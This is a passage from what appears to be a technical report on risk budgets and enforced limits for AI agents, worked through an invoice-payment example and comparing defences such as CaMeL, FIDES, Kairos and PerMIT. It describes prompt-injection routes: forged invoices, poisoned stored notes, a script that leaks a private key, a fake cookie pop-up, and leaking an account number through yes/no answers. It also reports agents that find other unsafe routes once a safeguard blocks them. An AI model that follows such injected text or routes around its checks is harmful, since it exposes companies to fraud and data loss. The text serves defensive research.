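The register predicts five double payments a year. The chance of at least one is over 99 percent, so a ceiling on that probability would be no help. For frequent, recoverable harm, it makes more sense to limit the expected loss:

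$$E[\text{loss}] = \sum_i n_i\,p_i\,L_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of occasions a year, $p_i$ is the probability of harm on each occasion, and $L_i$ is the average cost of that harm. Expected losses can be added together even when failures are linked. If correcting a double payment or a misread decimal comma takes £50 of staff time, the 30 such errors the company expects each year will cost £1,500. The company can compare that with the cost of preventing them.

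Expected loss is a poor guide to rare disasters because it treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £1 million the same as a certain loss of £1,000. A small company might easily absorb a £1,000 loss but go bankrupt if it lost £1 million.

Limits on the expected number of mistakes and limits on the chance of at least one mistake both handle clustered failures poorly. In the earlier example of 100 invoices with an unusual layout, suppose the failures are linked, so that the agent gets either all of the invoices wrong or none. The expected number of mistakes is the same as when the failures are independent, but the chance of at least one falls from 63 percent to 1 percent. The linked version would therefore meet a much lower ceiling on that chance, even though it can make 100 mistakes at once.

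Financial firms use two measures of losses in bad years. Value at risk is the amount that a year's losses will not exceed with a given probability, such as 95 percent. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst years, such as the worst 5 percent. Only expected shortfall can be safely divided into shares for individual agents. Suppose two agents each have an independent 4 percent chance of losing £100,000 in a year. Each has a 95 percent value at risk of zero, but the chance that at least one of them loses the money is 7.8 percent, so their combined value at risk is £100,000. Their expected shortfalls are £80,000 each and £103,200 combined, which is less than the £160,000 sum.

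Mohammadi acknowledges this weakness of value at risk but uses the measure because operators know it and can simulate it with little computation. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that expected shortfall has a weakness too, because recalculating it at each step does not automatically give consistent decisions over a whole sequence of actions.

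### Charging the budget and running out

A company can see money leave its account, but it can't see how much of a probability it has used. One solution is to charge every run an upper estimate of its chance of causing harm, given everything that has happened so far. Let $c_t$ be the charge for run $t$ and $B$ the budget. If the agent stops paying invoices unsupervised before the charges exceed $B$, then

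$$P(\text{at least one harm}) \le E\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le B$$

The first step holds because the chance of at least one harm never exceeds the expected number of harms. The company can base later charges on earlier results, but the guarantee fails if the charges are too low.

Suppose the company counts each routine invoice as a 1 in 10 million risk and each unusual one as a 1 in 100,000 risk. Over a year, 120,000 routine invoices add 1.2 percent and 5,000 unusual ones add 5 percent, for a total risk of 6.2 percent. With a budget of 5 percent, the agent would have to stop in October. Because the unusual invoices carry most of the risk, the company could instead have a clerk handle a quarter of them from January, about five each working day. The agent could then handle the rest all year, leaving aside the clerk's own mistakes.

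The company should decide in advance what happens when the budget runs out. It could hold all payments, send them to a person, or let the agent handle only routine invoices. If a manager approves an exception, Mohammadi would charge it to a separate, audited account and leave the original budget unchanged. The records then show which risks someone chose and which the system failed to stop.

When an agent exhausts its risk budget, refusing a single action may not be enough. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a safeguard blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The result comes from a single study and needs replication, but it suggests that the run should end when the budget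 is exhausted.

### Risk tokens and Fuzzy MLS

In 2004, JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, proposed a risk budget for military secrets in *Horizontal Integration*, a report for the Pentagon. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the panel wanted the government to first decide how many secret and top secret documents it could tolerate losing each year. The number had to be above zero, since every operation carries some risk. The government should then share more information until risk reached "its tolerable maximum (but no higher)".

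JASON proposed rating the risk of each transaction, whereas the existing system rated only the damage a document could do. In an example quoted by The Washington Times (2004), JASON said that showing a cleared person a document once on a secure screen is less risky than handing over a paper copy. JASON measured risk in tokens, with one token representing the risk of giving an average person with Secret clearance one day's access to one document, on screen only. People could trade tokens for different kinds of access, but the report gave no mathematical way to work out what a token was worth.

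Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, tried to supply one. The group, from IBM and the US Department of Defense, started from multi-level security (MLS), in which users may read only documents at or below their own clearance level. They replaced this yes-or-no rule with a price, equal to the probability of a leak times the value of the information. Their estimate of the probability that a reader gives in to temptation starts with an index:

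$$TI = \frac{a^{-(s-o)}}{m-o}, \qquad P_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(TI-\mathrm{mid})}}$$

The reader's clearance level is $s$ and the document's sensitivity level is $o$. The constant $m$ marks a level too sensitive for a machine to make the decision, and $a$, $k$ and $\mathrm{mid}$ set the shape of the curve. With the paper's example settings, a reader at level 5 has a 5.6 percent chance of leaking a level 5 document, a 27 percent chance of leaking a level 6 document, and a nearly 100 percent chance of leaking a level 7 document. A document's value rises tenfold with each level, so for this reader the expected loss from reading a level 6 document is about 48 times that from reading a level 5 document. A second formula, left out here, covers accidental leaks.

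The organisation sets a cap on its total risk and divides it into personal budgets. In IBM's prototype, a user states how much risk to accept for a query, and the software offers only plans within that amount. It then deducts the chosen plan's risk from the user's budget.

Cheng and colleagues admit that their probabilities are guesses, but argue that every access decision is a guess and that their method at least makes it explicit. That is a fair reason to use the probabilities to compare accesses, but not to treat them as frequencies. With the example settings, the calculated chance of a leak never falls below 4.7 percent, even when the most trusted reader opens the least sensitive document.

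Another version of the scheme deducts only the part of each risk above a "soft boundary" from the user's budget. Accesses below the boundary use none of the budget, however many there are. For an agent that makes 125,000 small, routine decisions a year, most of the risk might never be counted. The prototype's method suits agents better because it deducts the full amount for each access.

Risk-based access control did not become widespread. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* identifies one drawback, that a malicious user may do damage before the system responds. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, suggest that conventional controls worked well enough for people, who act slowly and fear consequences. They expect those controls to no longer be enough for agents, which act at machine speed and aren't deterred by punishment.

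### Privacy budgets and failure-rate bands

Differential privacy has a budget with a much firmer foundation. It limits how much the answers to questions about a database can reveal about any one person. Take two databases, $D$ and $D'$, that differ only in one person's record. A randomised method of answering, $M$, is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set of possible answers $S$,

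$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

Gray's probabilistic noninterference required the two probabilities to be equal, while this definition lets them differ by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$. If two answers have privacy losses of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the probabilities of the pair can differ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon_1} \times e^{\varepsilon_2} = e^{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}$. The losses add up, so ten answers with a loss of 0.1 each use up a budget of 1. This holds even if an attacker chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. More advanced theorems give smaller totals for long series of questions, but with a small probability that the guarantee fails.

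The amounts deducted from the invoice agent's risk budget add up in the same way, but no comparable proof supports them. In differential privacy, engineers choose the noise they add to each answer, so they can calculate the privacy loss. For example, adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, and noise of a known size hides that difference to a known degree. But nobody chose the distribution of an agent's mistakes, so the company has to estimate it, and a fraudster can change it.

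IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, is closer to the agent's situation because it deals with equipment that sometimes fails. It defines four safety integrity levels, each with one target failure range for protective functions that have to act no more than once a year and another for those that act more often or continuously.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent use) |
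|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The invoice budget allows about 0.05 wrong payments a year. Spread over the year's 8,760 hours, that is 5.9 per million hours, which falls within level 1, the least demanding level. A target of 4.1 in ten million sounds extreme mainly because the agent does so many runs.

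The standard sets its target for the protective function, such as an emergency shutdown, rather than for the machine it protects. The company can likewise set targets for the safeguards around the agent, and the last column of the division table gives the reduction they have to achieve.

The standard's treatment of software is a reason not to take the comparison further. The standard uses failure rates for hardware that wears out or breaks at random, but for design faults, including software bugs, it prescribes development methods that become stricter at higher levels. An agent's failures resemble both kinds, because sampling adds chance to weaknesses that all its copies share. A calculated failure rate for the agent could easily miss those shared weaknesses.

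### Risk budgets built for agents

Recent agent designs differ in what they count. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, gives an agent budgets for tool calls, text, time and risk. The risk budget caps the probability that any single change breaks the rules, but it doesn't limit the total risk across many changes. If each change had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the rules, an agent that made 125,000 changes would break them 12 or 13 times on average.

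Before a task starts, Du and colleagues' RATION system uses a language model to turn the user's request into explicit rules, such as a permitted recipient or a spending limit. The system also lists the allowed tools and sets thresholds for tool calls, changes to data and text processed. By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile from similar past tasks. During the task, the system keeps running totals, and conventional software checks every call. The software blocks calls that break an explicit rule or use an unlisted tool. When a call would exceed a threshold, the software prompts the agent to reconsider and raises that threshold by half.

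On DTap, the hardest of four benchmarks, RATION cut the success rate of injection attacks on GPT-5.4 from 38.7 to 16.5 percent, and the agent completed slightly more of its tasks. On the other three, tested with the older GPT-4.1, the rate fell to 1.4 percent or less.

Most of the improvement came from the explicit rules. In the telecoms part of DTap, they lowered the attack success rate from 42.3 to 14.7 percent, and the list of allowed tools then lowered it to 6.4 percent. Adding the thresholds did not lower it further. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, the thresholds reduced the rate from 5.9 to 1.4 percent, but the agent also completed fewer tasks under attack.

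The thresholds can catch an injection that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. They would do little to protect the invoice company, because a fraudster needs only one payment, which looks normal in any count of tool calls. They also aren't fixed limits, since five warnings raise a threshold to 7.6 times its original level.

Mohammadi measures the budget in money instead. The design gives a group of agents one shared account and charges it for each action before the action happens. The charge is the 95th percentile of the loss that would remain after any refund or recovery. Trusted software sets the charge, so an agent can't understate its own risk.

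In a simulation, 50 purchasing agents could each spend up to $50,000 per order, and their company would tolerate a total exposure of $250,000 a day. A price alert then prompted all of them to buy at once. With only individual limits, total exposure exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that amount, and with a thousand agents it reached 48 times that amount. A single budget shared by all the agents kept the total within the limit in every run. It allowed all the routine purchases before the alert but only 14 percent of the rush, and afterward even ordinary purchases had to wait for the next period.

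Those results depend on correct prices. When the charges were half the correct amount, 32 percent of runs exceeded the limit. When the event that set off the rush also cut the share of money that the company could recover, from 75 to 25 percent, 59 percent of runs exceeded the limit, although the accounts still showed the total within budget. Such links are common in recorded agent behaviour. In runs from AgentDojo, a test of injection attacks, a planted instruction produced the same outside action in an average of 84 percent of the runs that encountered it. An invoice company that priced each forgery separately could underestimate its risk in the same way.

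*Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a similar scheme modelled on insurance. The software deducts a toll for each action from a reserve. If the reserve can't cover the toll, the software substitutes a safer action or passes the decision on.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies a risk budget across the steps of a single task. If a step's estimated risk exceeds what is left of the budget, the software has the model propose another action and checks that one too. This gives a manipulated agent repeated chances to get past the check, so the number of new proposals needs a limit.

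### Objections to a stated ceiling

The probability of failure depends partly on attackers, who choose when and how often to act. The figure of 4.1 in ten million is an average over whatever invoices arrive. If fraudsters sent 2,000 forgeries instead of 200, the chance of paying at least one would rise from 3 to 26 percent, even if the safeguards still met their target of 1 in 6,700 for each forgery. The threat register records both the probability per forgery and the number expected, so the company can tighten its safeguards when more arrive. But an unrecognised forgery is counted against the risk budget as a routine invoice, so the ceiling on harm caused by attackers is only as reliable as the assumptions about their attacks.

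Very large losses can also make expected loss unusable as a budget. Suppose every loss is at least £1,000, one in ten exceeds £10,000, one in a hundred exceeds £100,000, and so on without end. These losses have no finite average, because each tenfold range adds as much to the average as the one before. Past losses would then be a poor basis for a budget, since one new loss could outweigh all the others. Expected shortfall has no finite value either, because it is an average of the largest losses. Value at risk is still finite, but it can't be safely divided. Setting a maximum loss makes the average finite. The average is about £4,900 if no loss can exceed £50,000, and about £11,800 if the maximum is £50 million. The company can cap payments, but it has no similar cap for leaked data or a damaged reputation. For those, limiting the probability of a loss is more useful than limiting the expected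 loss.

Some people object on moral grounds that stating an acceptable level of risk permits harm up to that level. JASON's advice to raise risk to the tolerable maximum does permit it. The usual reply is that a company without a number still accepts some risk but doesn't know how much. This reply is convincing when the company bears the loss itself, as when it pays a forged invoice. It is weaker when other people bear the loss, as when the agent leaks suppliers' bank details, because the directors can't consent on their behalf. British safety regulators partly address this by requiring firms to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, even risks already below the tolerable limit. The invoice company could adopt the same rule and refuse to treat unused budget as a reason to remove safeguards.

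An attacker who can't steal money may still use up the budget and stop the company from paying anyone. Under the monthly limit on refused forgeries, five clumsy emails would stop the agent. Smaller budgets within the main one limit the damage. In one of Mohammadi's simulations, a rogue group of agents used up a shared budget, and a well-behaved group could complete only 48 percent of its work. When the rogue group was limited to 60 percent of the budget, the well-behaved group completed 89 percent. The invoice company could give each supplier a separate budget, so that forgeries in one supplier's name would delay only that supplier's payments. A fraudster could still use many suppliers' names, so the company would also need enough staff to process urgent invoices by hand while the agent is stopped.

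## Enforcing limits that hold whatever the agent does

To stay within its risk budget, the company has to make paying a forged invoice 67 times less likely, and paying a fraudster after a change of bank details 1,300 times less likely. A better prompt or a newer model might help, but the company would still have to measure the new rate, and a fraudster could still raise it. Changing what the agent is allowed to do is often easier and more reliable.

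### Turning a probability into a permission

A hard limit is a restriction that software outside the model enforces on every action the agent might choose. There are four common ways to build one.

The company can remove a right altogether. The agent's payment requests currently state an amount and an account number. If the company deletes the account field and has the payment service look up the supplier's account in the register, the agent can no longer ask to pay an unregistered account. The set of permitted actions $M(h)$ then contains no such payment, so that claim no longer depends on the agent's probabilities $\pi$.

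The agent needs some right to spend money, so the company can only cap the amount. A cap on each payment still allows large losses. Suppose the company pays 500 invoices a day averaging £400, or about £200,000 in total. With a cap of £5,000 per payment, an agent that went wrong could send 500 payments at the cap in a day, or £2.5 million. A daily limit of £300,000 would cut that worst case by a factor of about eight. The payment service has to reserve each amount against the daily limit before it sends the payment, because otherwise several requests that arrive together could all pass the check and exceed the limit.

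Delaying an irreversible action gives somebody time to cancel it, but this only helps if somebody checks the queue of held actions. Most invoices aren't due for weeks, so the company could hold every payment for two working days with little disruption. A monitor that can hold an action and release it afterwards can also enforce strictly more rules than the monitors in Schneider's analysis, which have to judge an action when the program attempts it. *Kairos* relies on this result, which came after Schneider's. For example, such a monitor could release a payment only if the supplier does not disown the invoice within two days.

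Lastly, the company can require authority that the agent lacks. Only the finance manager's login can change the register, so the agent can't change it, whatever it outputs, unless it gets hold of that login. A forgery can still fool the manager, but the outcome no longer depends only on the model's behaviour.

### Keeping outsiders' text out of the plan

The invoice agent has to read text written by fraudsters. Two 2025 designs, CaMeL and FIDES, let an agent use this text as data while limiting the text's influence on the agent's next actions.

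CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, builds on Willison's 2023 idea of splitting the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. Applied to an invoice, they would work like this:

1. A privileged model reads only the company's own instruction and writes a plan, in the form of a short program in restricted Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
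3. When the plan needs a fact from the invoice, the interpreter passes the invoice to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as the amount due.
4. The interpreter stores the value with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it. The privileged model never sees the value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that looks at the tool, its arguments and their tags, and then allows or refuses the call.

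An injection in the invoice reaches only the quarantined model, so it can change a value but cannot add a step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity, meaning that the planner alone determines which calls the plan contains, their order and the conditions for each. An outsider can still influence which of the planned branches the program takes. For example, if the plan pays invoices that quote a valid purchase order and refers the rest to a clerk, a fraudster can try to get a false invoice paid by quoting a valid purchase order.

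The tags and policies are there to protect the values. Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample rule that forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. The invoice agent could not work under that rule, because every amount comes from an invoice, which is untrusted. The company would have to require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted amount.

To formalize this kind of protection, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models agents in a small formal language and proves that changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value labelled as trusted. CaMeL's actual interpreter does not guarantee this. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, the interpreter can miss dependencies that arise from branches the program did not take. Suppose a plan sets "urgent" to false, and changes it to true only if the email demands payment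 today. If the email makes no such demand, the second assignment never runs, and the variable keeps its trusted label even though its value depends on the email's content.

A model writes the plan, so the plan varies too. Foerster and colleagues compared plans that a model had written for the same task in AgentDojo and found an average overlap of only 0.39, where 1 means identical. CaMeL prevents outsiders from changing the plan but doesn't ensure that the plan is good. As with a policy, the invoice company can have a person review one plan and then lock it.

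The company can also check the plan automatically. CaMeLoT translates a plan into a diagram of states and tests every path through it before any tool runs. The company could use this to check that every path ends in either a payment or a referral to a clerk. That would partly support the claim about due dates, which no monitor can enforce by blocking actions. The method treats loops cautiously, so it rejects some safe plans, and it can't make the payment service respond.

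*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the ordinary loop in which the model picks one action at a time. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether to trust its source and one for who may read it. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without opening it. If the model opens the variable, its later requests count as untrusted, and FIDES blocks any consequential ones, such as payments. A separate rule stops data from going to anyone who may not read it.

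For secrets, the guarantee is that no tool call copies them directly into something an outsider can see. An outsider might still infer something about them from which tools the agent calls, or in what order. Costa and colleagues consider the stronger guarantee, noninterference, too restrictive because it would effectively ban almost every public action after the agent has read a secret.

The proof treats the model as deterministic. It can still cover an agent that samples its actions, because one can apply the argument separately to each possible sequence of random draws. The proof also assumes that the labels are correct and that both the user and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

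Both designs have trouble when the right steps depend on untrusted data. Costa and colleagues classify 44 percent of AgentDojo's banking tasks this way. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Paying invoices is easier to protect because the steps hardly change from one invoice to the next.

### Exceptions that let work continue

Combining data can only make its labels stricter. In *APPA*, a result based on two sources may be read only by people allowed to read both, and it takes the lower of the two trust levels. Suppose finance staff and auditors may read a trusted register entry, while finance staff and the supplier may read a suspicious email. A note that draws on both is suspicious, and only finance staff may read it. After reading enough data, an agent may have no useful actions left, so practical designs allow exceptions.

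FIDES can make an exception for short answers. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and must reply with yes or no, or with one item from a fixed list. A policy may then let the agent act on the reply, on the grounds that a yes or no carries only one bit of information, which is too little to contain an injected instruction. This is reasonable when the question is whether an email asks for a meeting. It gives little protection when the question is whether an invoice is genuine, because a fraudster needs only a false yes. An attacker who controls the replies to 27 yes-or-no questions can also spell out any eight-digit account number, because $2^{27}$ is about 134 million and there are only 100 million such numbers.

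In APPA, when a call fails a check, an outside authority (a fixed rule, a person or another model) can approve that call exactly as written. The approval covers only that call and cannot exceed limits the company registered in advance. The agent can also open a branch, a temporary copy of its conversation, to read something suspicious. The branch returns only values in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity level, and the software discards the rest. A manipulated branch can still return a false value that fits the format, so a company that trusts these values adds an assumption to its security claim.

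APPA guarantees that no call that fails its requirements for releasing data goes ahead without a specific, logged approval, even if an attacker controls everything the model reads. The guarantee depends on accurate descriptions of what each tool does. One of the test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it out in a single step. A monitor that checks only the data the agent already holds would allow the call, so APPA computes the label the call would produce before it runs.

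These exceptions account for much of APPA's usefulness. In one test of multistep office work, an agent using one of the three models completed 88 percent of its tasks. It completed 35 percent without the suggestions for resolving a blocked call, and 56.5 percent without branches. No attack succeeded against any of the three versions.

Protection depends on the rules as much as on the mechanism that enforces them. On the same test, attacks succeeded in 26 to 35 percent of episodes against agents that used FIDES-style protection. Those agents' policies had no rules about exact recipients or the order of steps, so the result doesn't show that FIDES itself is weaker.

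### Holding effects until there is more evidence

A monitor that must decide immediately whether to allow an action will sometimes lack the information it needs. Kairos illustrates this with an agent that follows a stranger's guide to setting up a software project. The guide includes a step that adds a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate guides include the same step, so Kairos lets the agent write the script to a private copy of the files and continue. When the agent next saves a new version, the script runs and tries to send out a private key. The monitor blocks that request and, on this evidence, also discards the script.

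The monitor holds actions in different ways depending on what they affect. It writes file changes to a copy. If an outgoing request only needs a confirmation, the monitor delays it and gives the agent a stand-in reply in the meantime. If the agent needs the real reply, as when fetching a web page, the monitor has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it.

A written policy makes most of the decisions. It blocks any action that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an action if the values that steer it, such as the recipient, match values from a trusted source and the data is allowed to go to that destination. It holds any other action for a second decision-maker, by default a language model. In the invoice system, the policy would release a payment to an account number that came from the register and hold one whose number appeared only in an email.

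*Kairos* guarantees that every effect goes through the monitor, that it waits there until released, and that a refused action never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold for any agent if there are no other channels to the outside, the monitor and its host computer work correctly, and the model's provider isn't helping the attacker. A company that doesn't want a language model deciding on held actions can have the monitor refuse everything the policy doesn't release, but the agent then completes far fewer tasks.

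Holding an agent's actions hurts long tasks most, because later steps may need the result of a held action. In a test of open-ended tasks under attack, tasks that continued past one held action kept 90 percent of their usefulness, and those that continued past two or more kept 62 percent.

### Guarantees that make no assumptions about the model

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose an operating system for agents that leaves the agent outside the trusted computing base. The agent can reach the model, its tools and its stored data only through three adapters, which the system controls. Its permissions are those that the developer, the operator and the current context all allow:

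$$S_{\text{eff}} = S_{\text{dev}} \cap S_{\text{ops}} \cap S_{\text{ctx}}$$

If the developer of the invoice agent lets it read emails, submit payments and issue refunds, but the company allows only reading and payments, the agent cannot issue refunds. A mistake in the developer's list can't give the agent permissions the company doesn't allow. If the agent starts a helper, the helper gets at most the agent's own permissions. The limits also apply inside tools. Before a tool starts, the system lists the files and network addresses the tool may use, and the operating system restricts the tool and every process it starts to that list.

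The design relies on agents being unable to bypass the adapters, and Zou and colleagues leave it to whoever deploys the design to ensure this. An agent that still had a password for the company's bank would escape the limits. The trusted part includes a registry that issues agents' identities, the local security software, the adapters and part of the operating system. Zou and colleagues don't claim that it is small, so it may not meet Anderson's third requirement. Some of its checks use language models, so claims that depend on those checks hold only with some probability. The limits on permissions have a firmer basis, though nobody has yet verified them by machine.

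*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has machine-checked proofs for a narrower problem, the poisoning of notes that an agent keeps between tasks. It keeps untrusted notes away from the main model and instead gives it opaque handles, which refer to the notes without revealing their contents. To use a note, the agent has to go through a confirmation gate, which displays the exact contents for a person or a model to accept or reject.

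Jiang and colleagues treat the main model as an arbitrary strategy that may depend on everything it has seen and on random draws, so their proofs hold whether the model is careful, erratic or hostile. They prove that every value reaching a sensitive tool, such as one that makes payments, is either something the user typed or something the user approved, character for character, for that tool.

The other theorem compares two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, that have the same typed inputs, the same random draws and the same starting point as far as the main model can see. The untrusted notes can differ in any way. Let $D$ be everything the gate displayed, together with the decisions, and let $B$ be what the agent did. Then

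$$D(\rho_1) = D(\rho_2) \;\Rightarrow\; B(\rho_1) = B(\rho_2)$$

A poisoned note can therefore affect the agent only by changing something that appears at the gate. Using the same random draws in both runs separates the effect of the note from the effect of chance.

The proofs assume that the software labels data by its source, never alters stored notes and displays them faithfully. The theorem about sensitive tools also assumes that whoever approves a value intends it for that tool. An approval covers one value for one tool and remains valid, but it isn't tied to a particular transaction. If the finance manager has approved £9,000 for one payment and supplier number 212 for another, the agent can combine them and pay £9,000 to supplier 212. PerMIT would also be a poor fit for the invoices themselves, because their amounts come from outsiders and most payments would have to wait for approval.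 It suits notes about suppliers, which change less often.

### What the protection costs

The table compares agents with and without each design. It omits AgentKernel because Zou and colleagues provide an architecture and a security analysis but no benchmark results. They expect its rule-based checks to take less than a millisecond. Bench-Corp is the test of office work described above, and Trojan Hippo tests attacks through stored notes. The PerMIT row compares an unprotected agent that searches its stored notes with one whose own model decides what to approve.

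| Design and test | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Attacks that succeed without it | Attacks that succeed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 38.0% | 47.0% | 0.2% |
| Kairos, AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 85.1% | 47.0% | 2.7% |
| Kairos without a second decision-maker | 82.7% | 42.7% | 47.0% | About the same as above |
| FIDES, AgentDojo banking, GPT-4o | 98.8% | 52.5% | 48 attacks | None |
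| APPA, Bench-Corp, three models | 90–92.5% | 88–90% | 30–39.5% | 0% |
| PerMIT, Trojan Hippo, GPT-5.4 | 99% (average score) | 83% (average score) | 20% | 0% |

CaMeL and the strict version of Kairos work quite differently, yet both finished only about 40 percent of the tasks. That seems to be roughly the completion rate to expect from a general-purpose assistant that refuses everything its rules can't justify. The tests ran without people, so nobody could approve a blocked action, and CaMeL would do better with a user present. Better models also raise the completion rate. On travel tasks, FIDES completed 41 percent with GPT-4o and 68 percent with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model.

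The checks take little computing time. Kairos adds about 2 milliseconds to each file operation and 1 millisecond to each network request. The extra work for the models adds more overhead. Kairos uses 18 percent more text when there is no attack, and CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as much input as an ordinary agent. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how long people would spend at PerMIT's gate, which could easily be its largest overhead.

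The attack figures are less informative than the completion figures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models, and APPA's developers left AgentDojo out of their own tests because leading models now resist its injections on their own. A guarantee also depends on its proof and assumptions, not on how many attacks fail. The tests can still reveal missing rules.

### What an agent can still do within its limits

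All the designs so far can apply a rule only when the meaning of an action is known. This is hard to determine when an agent operates a computer through its screen. Foerster and colleagues point out that the same click can log in, delete data or open a malicious website, depending on what is under the pointer. They adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner, which sees none of the screens, write a program with branches for every screen the agent might encounter.

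The program kept outsiders from adding steps, but it had serious drawbacks. On tasks chosen for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the protected agent completed 57 percent when success with any of five plans counted, and 28 percent with a single plan. It used almost twice as much text as an unprotected agent, and a version based on FIDES used nearly 30 times as much.

Outsiders could still mislead the agent about what was on the screen. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie-consent pop-up. The plan included a step for closing such pop-ups, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues tried cross-checking the screen against the page's code and asking a second model, but versions of their attacks got past both. They conclude that protection for the data behind a click will always be probabilistic. The invoice company should therefore connect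 its agent directly to the payment service rather than have it operate the bank's website.

Policies written by a model also let some attacks through. In Progent, a language model derives the permitted tool calls from each task. In the comparison that *Kairos* ran on AgentDojo, 11.5 percent of attacks against Progent succeeded. On open-ended tasks, Progent reduced successful attacks to 1.7 percent, but the agent completed only 6.7 percent of its tasks.

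Harmful actions that the rules permit are the largest remaining category. Zou and colleagues explicitly exclude poor decisions that comply with policy, which they treat as a matter of reliability. But an overpayment loses the company money whether or not it is classed as a reliability problem. It is more useful to assess how much harm a permitted mistake can do, and good limits can keep that harm tolerable.

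### Paying only accounts on the register

The invoice company can use simpler limits than these designs because its agent does only one job. The agent sends the payment service a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. It has no bank login and no other way to move money. The payment service then applies the following rules:

- It pays the account listed for that supplier in the register, which the agent can't write to.
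- It refuses an invoice number that it has already paid for the same supplier.
- It refuses amounts above £5,000, and amounts below a tenth of the supplier's smallest previous payment. A clerk handles these invoices.
- It stops at £300,000 a day and holds each payment for two working days.

The service should record an invoice as paid before it sends the money. *APPA* warns that an action may succeed even though the software never receives confirmation. If the service waited for confirmation before recording the payment, a lost message could lead it to pay the same invoice again.

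The claim that payments go only to registered accounts now depends on a trusted computing base made up of the service's lookup, the account register's access check, and the systems they run on. An engineer can read the lookup code and test it once for each kind of request. The rules change the threat register as follows.

| Harmful action | Expected per year before | Expected per year after |
|---|---|---|
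| Payment of a forged invoice | 2, to the fraudster | Up to 2, to the real supplier named on the invoice |
| Second payment of a genuine invoice | 5 | Close to 0, unless the agent misreads the invoice number |
| Wrong amount because of a decimal comma | 25 on average | Close to 0 |
| Proposal of a fraudster's bank details | 20 | 20 |

The limits catch nearly all decimal-comma errors because the errors are so large. If the agent reads 1.250,00 as 1.25, the amount falls far below the supplier's usual range, and if it reads it as 125,000, the amount exceeds the cap. Fraudsters no longer have a reason to forge invoices, since they no longer receive the money.

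The remaining errors are mostly smaller, such as paying £560 to a real supplier that invoiced £460. The company can usually recover an overpayment by deducting it from the supplier's next invoice. With 400 suppliers and 125,000 invoices a year, the average supplier sends about 300, so the next one should arrive within days.

A much looser target may therefore be acceptable, such as one run in 10,000 paying a real supplier the wrong amount. At that rate, the company should expect 12.5 such errors a year, which would cost £625 to correct at £50 of staff time each. This target is about 240 times looser than the earlier one of 4.1 in ten million, so the company needs far fewer test runs to check it.

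The budget for unrecoverable payments still applies to any overpayment that the company fails to get back within 60 days. A supplier might go bankrupt, or might have sent only one invoice and stop answering. The company can now use the 3 percent share that it had set aside for forged invoices. If a fraction $r$ of the 12.5 errors turns out to be unrecoverable, the limit is

$$12.5\,r \le 0.03 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \le 0.0024$$

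The company would have to recover all but about one in 400. That is plausible for regular suppliers but not for one-off ones, so the company might send invoices from new suppliers to a clerk. The target also covers only accidents. A dishonest supplier who notices that the agent accepts small overcharges could add one to every invoice. To prevent that, the service would need to compare amounts with purchase orders.

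None of this helps with the last row of the table, because a forged change that the finance manager approves still puts the fraudster's account on the register. Taking away the agent's right to propose changes would only send the forged emails directly to a person. The company could refuse to pay any new account for ten working days and have someone phone the supplier during that time on a number already on file. The software can enforce the wait, but a person still decides whether to pay and will sometimes get it wrong.

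## Adding monitors and human approval that sometimes fail

With the hard limits in place, the company's largest remaining threat is a forged request to change bank details. About 20 of these a year still reach the finance manager, and no fixed rule can tell them from genuine requests. The company could add a classifier to score each request, a second language model to judge it, or another person to review it, but any of these will sometimes be wrong.

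### Misses and false alarms

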